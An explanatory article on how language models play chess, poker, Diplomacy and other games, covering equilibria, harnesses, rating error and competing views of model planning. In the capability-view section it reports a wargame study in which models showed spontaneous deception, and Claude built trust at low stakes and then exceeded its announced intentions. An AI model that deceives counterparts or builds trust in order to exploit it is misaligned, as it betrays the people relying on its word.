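# Strategic play and long-range planning by language-model agents in games and negotiations

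## What strategic play is and how it is measured

Strategic play means choosing actions whose value depends on later events and on what other players do. Artificial intelligence researchers have used games to study it for decades. For most of that time the players were specialized systems, built or trained for one game or one family of games. More recently researchers have given the same games to general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which companies train for many tasks rather than for a particular game. These models now play chess, poker and the board game Diplomacy, haggle over prices, and act as national leaders in simulated wars.

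People test models with games because a game has a clear result and gets harder as the opponents improve. Google gave both reasons in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* in August 2025, when it launched Game Arena, a public platform where models play each other. Google also said that on ordinary tests a model may just be remembering answers from its training data.

A game result mixes several abilities, though. In chess, knowing how a knight moves is knowledge of the rules. Seeing that the knight can attack the king and queen together, and so win the queen next move, is tactics: a short sequence that the player can work out to the end. Giving up a pawn for open lines that may matter twenty moves later, against an opponent who will try to close them, is strategy. The line between tactics and strategy is blurry, but for language models it is important to separate both from knowledge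 of the rules. *AutoHarness* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, reports that 78% of the losses of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a Game Arena chess competition came from illegal moves. Such losses are poor evidence about planning. Nor does making legal moves show that a model can plan. *LLM Chess* (2025) tested more than 50 models and let them ask for a list of legal moves, yet only the strongest reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, could consistently beat an opponent that moved at random.

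### Kinds of games

The games that researchers use differ mainly in four ways. Some have hidden information, meaning facts that matter to the game but that some players cannot see. Games also differ in the number of players, in whether the players' interests conflict fully or only in part, and in horizon, the number of decisions over which a plan must hold.

| Game | Hidden information | Players | Interests | Horizon |
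|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | None | 2 | Fully opposed | About 40 moves a side |
| Two-player poker | The opponent's cards | 2 | Fully opposed | Up to four betting rounds a hand |
| Haggling over a used car | Each side's limit price | 2 | Partly shared, since both may prefer a deal to none | A few offers |
| Werewolf | Who is on which team | Several, in two teams | Opposed between teams, shared within them | A few rounds of talk and voting |
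| Diplomacy | Private talks and unrevealed orders | 7 | Partly shared while an alliance lasts | Dozens of turns |
| Pokémon, played alone | Unexplored parts of the world | 1 | No rival with a stake in the result | Thousands of decisions |
| Civilization | Unexplored map, rivals' plans | Several | Partly shared | Hundreds of turns |

Google DeepMind gave the first property, imperfect information, as its reason for adding poker and Werewolf to Game Arena. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that real-world decisions are rarely made with the perfect information that chess players have.

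In Diplomacy, seven players compete for a majority of the 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. Each turn, they all write their orders in secret and reveal them together, and an attack often needs the support of another player's army. Players can exchange messages before writing orders in full-press games, but not in no-press games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, call the game zero-sum because the players divide a fixed total, so one player's gain is always somebody's loss. Two players in a zero-sum game have no reason to cooperate, but in Diplomacy any two players can both gain at the expense of the other five.

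### Search, self-play and equilibrium in one small game

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) uses a variant of Rock-Paper-Scissors that is small enough to solve by hand. The rules are the usual ones, except that the winner takes two points instead of one, and the loser loses two, whenever either player shows Scissors. Suppose the opponent plays Rock with probability r, Paper with probability p and Scissors with probability s. The average return on each action is then:

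- Rock: 2s − p
- Paper: r − 2s
- Scissors: 2p − 2r

An opponent who wants to be impossible to exploit must make all three equal to zero. That requires r = p = 2s, and since the probabilities add up to one, the opponent must play 40% Rock, 40% Paper and 20% Scissors. If both players use this mix, neither gains by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies with that property is called a Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium. Someone who plays each action a third of the time, which is the equilibrium in the ordinary game, loses an average of a third of a point per round to an opponent who always plays Rock.

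Search means working through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. A chess program looks some number of moves ahead, estimates the value of each position it reaches, and works back to the best first move. This method does not recover the 40/40/20 mix in a version of the small game where the second player chooses after the first but without seeing the first choice. If the first player looks one move ahead and assumes that the opponent will play the 40/40/20 mix, Rock, Paper and Scissors all have an expected value of zero. The search therefore gives the first player no reason to prefer the mix over always playing Rock, which the opponent could exploit by switching to Paper.

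Ordinary search has trouble with games in which players have hidden information. A good chess move is good however often a player chooses it, but the value of a bluff in poker depends on how often the player bluffs (Facebook AI, 2019). In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) adapted search to these games by including in each position the probabilities of the facts that players cannot see. They proved that self-play with this search converges to an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game.

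Self-play is training in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, if each new copy learns only to beat the last one, training cycles from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, self-play in games such as poker can cycle in the same way and end in strategies that are easy to exploit.

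Poker programs commonly get around the problem by tracking regret. After each round, the program works out how much more every other action would have earned and adds this to a running total for that action. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. Suppose the program opens with Paper and loses two points to Scissors. Rock would have won two, so the regret for Rock rises by four. Scissors would have tied, so its regret rises by two. In the next round, the program plays Rock with probability two thirds and Scissors with probability one third. Its strategy keeps changing from round to round, but the average over all rounds approaches 40% Rock, 40% Paper and 20% Scissors.

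### Why the guarantee stops at two players

To see why the average settles, suppose that after many rounds the first player has averaged g points a round, and that no single fixed action would have improved either player's average by more than a small amount e. Because the game is zero-sum, the second player has averaged −g. So no action earns the first player more than g + e against the second player's average strategy, and no action by the second player holds the first player's average strategy to less than g − e points. When both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2e by switching alone, and e shrinks toward zero as the rounds accumulate.

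In their paper on the poker program Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain that a player with an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the rules favor neither side or the players alternate sides. They also note that if the two players find different equilibria, their strategies still form an equilibrium when paired.

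Programs for large games only come close to this ideal, and even one that beats top human players can still have large weaknesses. Bakhtin and Wu's team trained an agent called DORA by self-play on a two-player version of Diplomacy, and it scored 78% against top human players after a correction for luck. The researchers then trained another program solely to beat DORA, and it won about 90% of the time.

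With seven players the argument fails, because one player's average result no longer determines anyone else's. Such a game can also have many equilibria, and strategies taken from different ones may not form an equilibrium when combined. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Each of the infinitely many even spacings is an equilibrium, but if every player works out a different one, they will probably end up unevenly spaced.

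Something similar seems to have happened to DORA in seven-player no-press Diplomacy. An agent as strong as its opponents would average a score of one seventh, or 14.3%. One DORA agent among six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games, scored 11%, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. In a test of two separately trained versions of DORA, one agent of the first version scored 7.5% against six of the second, and the reverse matchup gave 3.2%. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute these low scores to each training run settling on its own conventions. An order to support an attack works only if it matches the attack exactly, so an agent with different conventions is useless as an ally.

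Games that involve talk add conventions of language to those of play. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues note in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (2022) that earlier agents trained by self-play succeeded at their tasks using language that people could not interpret. They add that in games involving cooperation, an agent trained by self-play without human data is not guaranteed to play well with people, even with unlimited computing power.

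Self-play can still work without the guarantee. Pluribus learned six-player poker by self-play and beat elite professionals. Facebook AI, which helped build it, observes that poker gives players little opportunity to communicate or collude. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) makes that intuition more precise by showing that strategies from self-play carry over to new opponents if the game is close enough, in a technical sense, to a set of separate two-player games. Six-player poker is plausibly closer to this than Diplomacy, where much depends on who helps whom.

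Specialized systems have long succeeded with these methods. Deep Blue used search to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016. Libratus beat top professionals at two-player poker in 2017, and Pluribus did the same at six-player poker in 2019. In 2022 Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game in an online full-press Diplomacy league. When Google launched Game Arena in 2025, it acknowledged that specialized chess programs such as Stockfish would beat every leading general-purpose model.

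### What a harness does in one turn

A language model takes in and produces text, so it needs other software, called a harness, to move a piece. The harness describes the game to the model and carries out the model's moves. In longer games, it may also store notes and offer tools.

In the code for Google DeepMind's *Game Arena*, a library of games called OpenSpiel tracks the chess position and writes it out in standard notation, as a line of letters and numbers. The harness puts that line into a prompt and adds which side the model is playing. Depending on the settings, it may also add the earlier moves, a list of legal moves or a picture of the board. The model writes its reasoning and ends with a move in a fixed format. A parser, which can be a few lines of code or a second language model, extracts the move, and the harness checks whether it is legal. If it isn't, the harness can prompt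 the model again a limited number of times, usually with a note about the mistake. Once it has a legal move, OpenSpiel updates the board and the opponent's turn begins.

Almost every step involves a decision about what the test should measure. *Create an LLM Harness*, a guide from Kaggle, which hosts Game Arena, tells developers to explain the rules but give no strategy advice. It also tells them to leave out the list of legal moves in most games, because a model might pick from the list instead of thinking about the position. *LLM Chess*, by contrast, let models ask for the list. By default, Kaggle's harness calls the model at most twice before giving up on a turn.

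The code that extracts a model's move from its response can distort measurements of strategic play. When some parsers found no properly formatted answer, they searched the model's reasoning for anything that looked like a move, which could be one the model had considered and rejected. In the records of one game, Kaggle counted 7,477 cases in which the parser had substituted a move the model never explicitly chose. These cases affected 74% of the episodes, so the play in those records partly reflects the parser's behavior as well as the model's strategy.

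### Elo ratings and their error

Many of these tests report an Elo rating, a number for playing strength that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. The gap between two ratings predicts the score. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then A's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Suppose A is rated 200 points higher. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316. So E = 1/1.316, which is about 0.76. A should take 76 points from 100 games, and B should take 24.

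The formula can also be used to estimate a rating gap from a score, and the estimate is more precise when there are more games. If a model wins 15 of 20 games against one opponent, with no draws, its 75% score corresponds to a gap of 191 points. The standard error of a score p over n games is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which here is almost 10 percentage points. Two standard errors either way give scores from 56% to 94%, and rating gaps from about 40 points to about 490. The model could therefore be slightly stronger than its opponent or much stronger. After 400 games with the same 75% score, the range narrows to between 153 and 234 points.

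The number of games behind published ratings varies widely. In two-player Diplomacy, Bakhtin and Wu's team played 100 games against each of several opponents and reported standard errors of about 13 points. Google promised more than a hundred matches between every pair of models in Game Arena, while the organizers of the August 2025 chess list ran 40 or more per pairing, according to a quote from them on the chess news site Chessdom. Taken alone, 40 games between two evenly matched models leave the rating gap uncertain by about 114 points in either direction, or somewhat less if many of the games are draws. Games against other opponents on the list help to reduce that uncertainty. Luck adds to the uncertainty in poker, where Pluribus still had a standard error about half the size of its winning margin after 10,000 hands against professionals.

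The other problem, which more games do not solve, is that the formula uses only the difference between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating on a list would leave every prediction unchanged. Ratings from different pools of players can therefore be compared only if the pools share opponents of known strength and the playing conditions match.

For example, the 2025 Game Arena list gave OpenAI's o3 an estimated human rating of 1686, with Grok 4 second at 1395. Because both ratings come from the same list, the 291-point gap can be used to predict that o3 would score about 84% against Grok 4. *LLM Chess*, which played models against chess engines, rated o3 at 758. Applying the formula to the 928-point difference between o3's two ratings would give o3 an expected score of more than 99% against itself. In *LLM Chess*, o3 ran at low reasoning effort, which limits how much text it can think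 through before answering, and faced different opponents through a different harness. *LLM Chess* also found that results varied widely with the format of the prompt and conversation alone, so no fixed number of points would convert one rating into the other.

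## Four views of how well language models strategize

OpenAI's o3 has been given chess ratings of both 1686 and 758. These ratings could be used to argue that language models are good at strategy, that they are bad at it, or that neither number means much until the gap is explained. Researchers' opinions fall roughly into four views. The capability view is that strategic skill rises with general capability. The pattern view is that strategic skill lags behind general capability because models recognize patterns more than they plan. The harness view is that many scores measure the harness as much as the model. The search view is that the best play still comes from search and from training on the particular game. Few researchers hold only one of these views, and Google DeepMind's publications contain material that supports all four.

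### The capability view

Google DeepMind writes in its September 2026 technical report on Game Arena that "gameplay strength naturally increases as models evolve". Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on the chess leaderboard in February 2026, and Kelly similarly presents their gain over the Gemini 2.5 generation as a sign of how fast models are improving.

The best argument for this view is that a single model improves at many things at once, though it wasn't built for any of these games. Google DeepMind tested off-the-shelf models without extra training or tools. Its Stockfish evaluations of the positions showed that the models were roughly level in the opening, but the gaps between them grew in the middlegame and endgame. Memorized moves help most in the opening, so the stronger models were probably choosing better moves in positions they had not seen before.

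Payne (2026) bases the argument in *AI Arms and Influence* on how models reason about each other. Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in simulated nuclear crises, and reports spontaneous deception, "rich theory of mind" (reasoning about what an adversary believes and will do) and credible assessments of their own abilities. In *Shall we play a game?*, an account for general readers, Payne (2026) writes that Claude kept its word while the stakes were low, then used the trust it had built to go further than it had announced. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) had already argued, in a wargames paper also titled *Shall We Play a Game?*, that language models were rapidly approaching human experts at strategic planning.

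### The pattern view

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether language models have "genuine strategic reasoning" or mainly recognize patterns. They chose chess partly because it has around 10^47 possible positions, far too many for a model to have seen in training. None of the 13 models they tested could beat Maia-1100, a chess program that plays like a human amateur, and they conclude that the models' strategic reasoning is inadequate.

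*Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect language models to struggle with strategy. McBride, a management scholar, attributes both the successes and the failures of these models to a design that detects and generates patterns in text and is sensitive to how often each pattern appears in the training data. Such a system should be good at producing the usual answer, but a strategist often needs an unusual one. McBride considers some strategic tasks "fundamentally misaligned" with how models associate one piece of text with another.

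The same worry appears in work on war and policy. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists a "failure of strategic imagination" among five ways that wargames run with language models can go wrong, though without attributing it to pattern recognition. Matlin argues that ordinary benchmarks cannot show that models are safe to rely on in open-ended wargames, where a model's text determines both what a player attempts and what happens as a result.

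Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They are writing about whether AI can do AI research, and their evidence is that expert reviewers rejected papers produced by leading agents. A program can check who won a chess game, but a negotiation or a simulated crisis may end without any agreed measure of who played well. If the idea extends to games, we would therefore expect fast progress at chess and slow progress in crisis simulations. Liu and colleagues, however, found serious weaknesses in chess.

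### The harness view

The harness view has few outright advocates and appears mostly where researchers explain how they ran their tests. *AutoHarness* and *LLM Chess* come closest to arguing for it. *AutoHarness* traced most of one model's chess losses to illegal moves, and *LLM Chess* found that scores varied widely with prompt format.

The argument is that if a model's score changes when only the software around it changes, the score measures the model and the software together. Liu and colleagues gave most of their models a list of legal moves because the models could not play effectively without one. When they forbade the models to write out any reasoning before moving, nearly all of them played poorly.

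A model's score also depends on its instructions. Google DeepMind consulted professional poker players about its poker prompt, in which it tells models to maximize their expected winnings, play close to an equilibrium by default, and deviate only to exploit an opponent. Without such instructions, the team says, a model could reasonably decide to protect its bankroll or to entertain. Its score would then partly reflect its guess about what the researchers wanted.

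Giving every model the same harness also doesn't make the comparison fair if the same words affect models differently. A study by a fellow of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, found that identical instructions to be rational moved different model families in opposite directions. Similarly, *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that the best planning routine, a fixed procedure for planning and carrying out a task, depended on both the task and the model, although it tested general agent tasks and not strategy games.

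### The search view

The search view comes from the researchers who built the specialized systems. Their evidence was that Brown and Sandholm's poker programs and Bakhtin and colleagues' Diplomacy agents beat strong humans when general-purpose models could barely play. Google DeepMind still describes the two-player poker in Game Arena as a game in which AI has already surpassed humans, referring to Libratus, one of Brown and Sandholm's programs.

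Kelly points out that Stockfish evaluates millions of positions per second. A language model that reasons in words can examine only a tiny fraction as many, so it has to choose the right moves to consider.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model near the bottom of their leaderboard, first on chess discussions and recorded games and then with rewards based on Stockfish's evaluations. When given a list of legal moves, it became the strongest of the models that do not write out long reasoning. They also cite a chess-only network that reached grandmaster level by learning from Stockfish's evaluations, with 270 million parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Qwen3-8B.

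*Legal Is Not Good* (2026) uses a new strategy game, which partly addresses the objection that chess is a special case because programmers have had decades to perfect Stockfish. One low-cost AI agent, gemini-decision, lost all 50 of its games to a program that follows rules written for the game. Against a program that looks ahead, it won 11, lost 38 and drew one.

### Which views can be true together

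The capability and search views hardly conflict, since language models can be improving while search programs still play better. A general-purpose model could improve greatly every year and still lose every game to Stockfish. The pattern and search views support each other, because if models are good at recognizing promising moves but bad at checking them, a search program could do the checking.

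The capability and pattern views have much in common. Kelly says that language models play chess by pattern recognition and "intuition", which narrow down the moves worth considering, and that people do much the same. On this account, models get better at strategy by getting better at pattern recognition. The two views mainly disagree about whether better pattern recognition will keep improving strategy. McBride thinks that for some tasks it will not, in which case general progress of the present kind would not be enough.

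Matlin's two papers, published a year apart, can both be right, because a model can plan nearly as well as an expert and still be unsafe to rely on. An army would want to know how such a model fails before taking its advice.

The harness view is compatible with all the others. It mainly weakens the evidence for them, because a gain that looks like better planning may come from a better prompt.

### The points in dispute

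Six questions separate the views:

1. Do models look ahead? *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested this by disguising tic-tac-toe. In one version, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Written into a magic square, the winning triples are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals of the familiar board. Models that had merely memorized tic-tac-toe should have played this version worse, but most did about as well as before. That counts somewhat against the pattern view, though less than it might, because the models' reasoning shows that they often recognized the game from its rules. The most advanced models tested still made early mistakes at Connect Four. More direct evidence is scarce: *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, finds that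 researchers have studied how players evaluate positions and choose moves much more than how they plan.

2. Do they model other players? Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple statistical tools to read hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the internal activity of three open-weight models. For four of the five kinds of fact, these readings were more accurate than the models' own answers when asked. Acting optimally on the readings would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. So a model may have a good estimate of its opponent and still fail to state it or use it. This complicates both sides of the argument, since Payne's evidence for theory of mind is largely what models wrote, and a bad move does not show that a model misread its opponent.

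3. Does a plan survive long play? Sobotka and colleagues found that as a game went on, the models' estimates drifted away from what the rules of probability require. In Game Arena, weaker chess models attempted more illegal moves late in the game. The pattern view takes such decay as a sign that there was never much of a plan. On the harness view, the model may just need better notes.

4. What does the harness contribute? Some of the apparent benefit of a good planning routine may come from extra attempts. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, picking the best routine for each task in hindsight beat using any single routine throughout. But allowing the best single routine three retries removed nearly all of that advantage. A harness can also shape the reasoning that researchers want to observe. Payne required every model to assess its opponent and forecast the opponent's next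 action before choosing its own.

5. How fast does skill grow? Payne ran one tournament with three models, which says nothing about a trend. Game Arena could reveal one if enough models stay on its lists from year to year, but Google DeepMind acknowledges that comparisons over time get harder as companies retire old models.

6. Does skill carry over? In Game Arena, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first at chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker, where GPT-5.2 came first. Nine models have published figures for both chess and poker, and the correlation between their two rankings is only about 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate link. Carry-over from games to practical settings is a further step, and Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, argue that scores on a few well-known games do not allow confident predictions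 about marketplaces and auctions. Liu and colleagues offer a hopeful sign, since their chess-trained model also improved at programming, mathematics and logic.

### What would count against each view

The capability view would be hard to defend if new models kept improving at mathematics and programming but did no better against the same opponents in several games with the same harness. The low correlation between chess and poker performance is weaker evidence against it, because all the models could be improving at both games from different starting points.

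The strongest evidence against the pattern view would be a model that played newly invented games about as well as familiar ones of similar difficulty, including in positions that demand long calculation. Disguised versions of old games can't settle this if models recognize the originals. Shadarevian and colleagues' method of generating new games by computer is better suited to testing it.

If several teams each wrote their own harness and found the same ranking of models with similar gaps, the harness view would be much weaker. Google DeepMind took a small step toward this test by repeating its chess tournament from 20 popular openings instead of letting the models choose their own. The ranking stayed similar, but the rest of the harness was unchanged.

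The search view predicts that no general-purpose model will beat the best specialized systems without search tools or special training. A model that did so over enough games would refute this view, but its developer would have to disclose whether it had been trained on that game. In *Legal Is Not Good*, an agent called nimble-decision won 32 of 50 games against the look-ahead program but only 40% of its games against the rule-based program. Beating a simple search program at a new game is also a much weaker result than beating Stockfish at chess.

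## Chess and Go without an engine

A chess engine such as Stockfish keeps an exact copy of the board, generates every legal move and searches through the replies. A language model that plays from text has to reconstruct the board from its prompt, work out which moves are legal, predict the opponent's replies and judge the resulting positions. It does this either in the text it writes or in its internal computation.

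### From a line of text to a move

Most harnesses describe a chess position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation, which lists the board row by row, using letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. The row 4P3 means four empty squares, a white pawn and three more empty squares. A model has to count to know that this pawn stands on the e-file, the fifth from the left. To know whether a rook further up the board attacks the pawn, it has to repeat the count in every row between them and check that the fifth square is empty.

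*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tested these skills separately with 3,500 questions. GPT-5 did best of the 15 models. It correctly answered 97% of the questions about the rules and the current board, but only 40% of those about how far ahead one side was, where guessing among the five options would score 20%. Even GPT-5 sometimes misplaced a knight or invented a piece, and then chose an illegal move. Overall scores rose significantly when the researchers added a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt, so misreading the board caused a good part of the errors.

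A model has more trouble working out the position when it gets only the moves played so far. Liu and colleagues tested this in what they call blindfold mode. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking chose a legal move 91% of the time with the position in the prompt but no list of legal moves, and 44% of the time in blindfold mode. The figure for o3 fell only from 98% to 87%. An illegal move might be a bishop passing through a pawn or a capture on an empty square.

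A model can also fail to produce a legal move even when it can look one up. *LLM Chess* offered a list of legal moves on request, but non-reasoning models still lost an average of 72% of their games against an opponent that played random moves because they broke the format or ran out of attempts. They won fewer than 1% of their games.

A player that fails to foresee a reply usually blunders, making a legal move that loses a piece or the game. *LLM Chess* counts a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31% of its moves, or about 12 times in a 40-move game, while o4-mini at medium reasoning effort blundered on 4%.

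Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, asked newer models to predict the whole sequence of moves by both sides. They counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points. In 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini 3.1 Pro's first move avoided a mistake 89% of the time, but its full sequence did so only 63% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures were 87% and 62%. Some drop is inevitable because longer sequences offer more chances for mistakes, but in about a quarter of the positions these models chose an acceptable first move and misjudged what would follow.

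Poor judgment of the resulting position is harder to spot in a game. A model might exchange queens because the pieces look equal afterwards, and 20 moves later be unable to defend its weak pawns. Wen and colleagues found another kind of failure, in which GPT-5 analyzed a position correctly and then submitted a worse move.

### Ratings in November 2026

One public list rates language models on the scale that the free chess site Lichess uses for slow, "classical" games. The models play each other and several programs with known Lichess ratings, including two versions of the human-like program Maia. On each turn, a model receives the position in notation and as a text diagram, the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning. It gets one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move loses the game. These were some of the ratings in November 2026:

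| Model and reasoning effort | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 |
| o3 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 |

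The order near the top is uncertain because there are so few games. Gemini 4 Carbon leads GPT-6 Astra by 247 points, give or take about 230 if the errors in the two ratings are independent, so it is probably the stronger player. GPT-6 Astra's 129-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 could easily be luck. Gemini 4 Carbon is rated lower at high reasoning effort, at 2101, but that rating comes from a single game, which it lost.

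Lichess ratings also run higher than those of FIDE, the international chess federation. A rough conversion based on a survey of players puts Gemini 4 Carbon at about 2130 on FIDE's scale, GPT-6 Astra at about 1760 and Claude Fable 5.2 at about 1650. The list's author expects models to do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better than programs at finding and exploiting an opponent's habits.

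Illegal moves are now rare among the leading models. Claude Fable 5.2's first attempt at a move is legal 98.2% of the time. If its errors are independent, it has about an even chance of making at least one illegal attempt in a 40-move game. It forfeits only if the retry is also illegal.

Newer models outperform those tested in both large chess studies from 2025. Maia-1100, which no model could beat in Liu and colleagues' tests, is rated 1628 on the public list. About twenty language-model entries now rank above it, counting each reasoning setting separately, and 15 of them also rank above the stronger Maia-1900. In *LLM Chess*, o3 at medium effort was the only model to win every game against the random opponent. On the public list, o3 is now about 900 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon.

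### Why a model from 2023 still ranks so high

OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, released in September 2023, has a rating of 1643, well above many later OpenAI models, such as GPT-5.2 at high effort (1072) and GPT-5.5 at its highest setting (501 after 55 games). It plays without writing out any reasoning and costs about four cents a game. The closely related chat model gpt-3.5-turbo has a rating of −500, and fewer than half of its first attempts at a move are legal.

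The likely explanation is that the instruct model continues a text, while the chat model answers a user. The internet has many written records of chess games, so a model trained to predict text also learns which moves tend to follow which. Given the record of a game in progress, it can choose a move by predicting what comes next. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who found that the model could play when given the game in the standard format for such records. They add that deeper analysis pointed to memorized patterns rather than reasoning. Later training for conversation or step-by-step problem solving may have made this knowledge harder to use, but that would not explain why some chat models lost so much more of it than others.

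The instruct model's rating partly supports the pattern view, since it shows that a model can play like a decent amateur without visible planning. But written reasoning greatly improves the play of some newer models. Gemini 3 Flash is rated 328 at its minimal reasoning setting and 1866 at medium, although the patterns it learned in training are the same at both settings.

### One model, two ratings

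GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 1587 on the public list and 2071 in the study by Bhaskar and colleagues. Both tests used high reasoning effort and both scales refer to Lichess, so the 484-point gap needs an explanation.

The opponents were very different. Bhaskar and colleagues had each model play four games against each of eight programs, which they rated from 1978 to 2865. A player with a true rating of 1587 would expect to score about one point in those 32 games, and a player with a true rating of 2071 about seven and a half. By the usual formula, the standard error of the higher rating is about 90 rating points, so luck could explain some of the gap between the two ratings but hardly all of it.

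The scales differ too. The public list uses Lichess's ratings for slow games, while Bhaskar and colleagues compare their results with grandmasters' ratings at blitz, or fast chess. A difference of scale should move every model by a similar amount, however, and this one does not:

| Model, at high effort | Public list | Bhaskar and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2178 | 2201 | 23 |
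| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1587 | 2071 | 484 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 735 | 1822 | 1,087 |

The two tests rank the models in the same order and give Gemini almost the same strength. Something about the public list's conditions seems to hurt the two OpenAI models. It may be the prompt, which on the list includes the model's earlier reasoning. Bhaskar and colleagues tested the moves that models recommend when they explain a position, and started every game from one of two standard openings. Another possibility is that the two models play inconsistently. A model that usually plays well but sometimes plays very badly will lose to weak opponents more often than its good games suggest, and the public list includes many weak opponents.

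*LLM Chess* gives clearer evidence of how prompts affect play, because it changed one thing at a time. Against the random opponent, o4-mini at low effort scored 73% when it had to request a diagram of the board and 95% when the harness used Forsyth–Edwards Notation instead. Grok 3 Mini scored a little over 60% with either format. Removing the list of legal moves cut Grok 3 Mini's score to 37% but raised o4-mini's from 73% to 87%. Each score comes from 30 games, so a ten-point difference means little, but Grok 3 Mini's drop of about 25 points is harder to attribute to chance.

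The pool of opponents can also change the rating gap between two players. In Liu and colleagues' ratings, o3 was 272 points below Maia-1100, close to the 294-point gap on the public list. But Maia-1100 was only 696 points above a random player in their ratings, compared with 1,228 on the public list. Part of the reason is that many of the models in their pool forfeited games by making illegal or badly formatted moves, which gave the random player unearned wins. The public list assigns its random player a rating of 400, the lowest Lichess allows.

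### New puzzles and five human players

Puzzles avoid some of these problems because every model gets the same positions. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) has 100 positions that appear nowhere else. To make them, a program played six random moves for each side and then let Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Full-strength Stockfish then searched the finished games for positions with a single best move that the player had missed. The program discarded positions where that move was an obvious capture. A model receives each position in notation and must name the best move.

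Five people each tried about 20 of the puzzles, without engines or AI:

| Player | Rating | Correct | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2400 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 2.0 |
| B | 2035 | 15 of 20 (75%) | Not reported |
| C | 2265 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3.2 |
| D | 1700 | 9 of 19 (47%) | 6.5 |
| E | 2000 (online) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6.8 |

All but the last of these ratings come from the US Chess Federation. The scores do not follow the ratings closely, which is unsurprising when two or three puzzles can change a player's place. Together the five players solved 57 of 99, or 58%. In December 2025, the best model scored less than 40% on the full set. The players' sample was also slightly harder than the full set, since models score about five points lower on it.

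That model score predates Gemini 3.1 Pro and all newer models, so it is weak evidence of how today's leading models compare with the five players. Epoch AI released a second version of the test in October 2026 and ran as many models on it as it could, with broadly similar results. An outside audit had found that several Claude configurations often used up their text allowance without submitting an answer, which was scored as wrong. The new harness shows a model how much of its allowance is left and prompts it for an immediate move if it runs out.

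### How QUEEN learned to play like a grandmaster

The strongest player in Bhaskar and colleagues' study was their own QUEEN, a specialized system built in stages, partly from a general-purpose model. Its rating was 2697, while the median grandmaster has a Lichess blitz rating of 2730. QUEEN has about 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns, and the researchers estimate that the leading general-purpose models have around a thousand times as many.

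The researchers started with two existing networks. One was a version of Leela, a 240-million-parameter chess network that plays at a near-superhuman level without search but produces only moves and win probabilities. The other was SmolLM3, a small language model with almost no chess training. They connected the two with added layers that let the language model use Leela's internal representation of the board as it writes each word.

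Next, they trained those layers on questions whose answers a program could check. The questions were first about which pieces stood where, and later about which moves were legal, what the board would look like after up to eight moves, and what would then be possible. By the end, the system answered 96% of the hardest kind correctly. This stage covers much of what general-purpose models get wrong when they try to rebuild and update a board.

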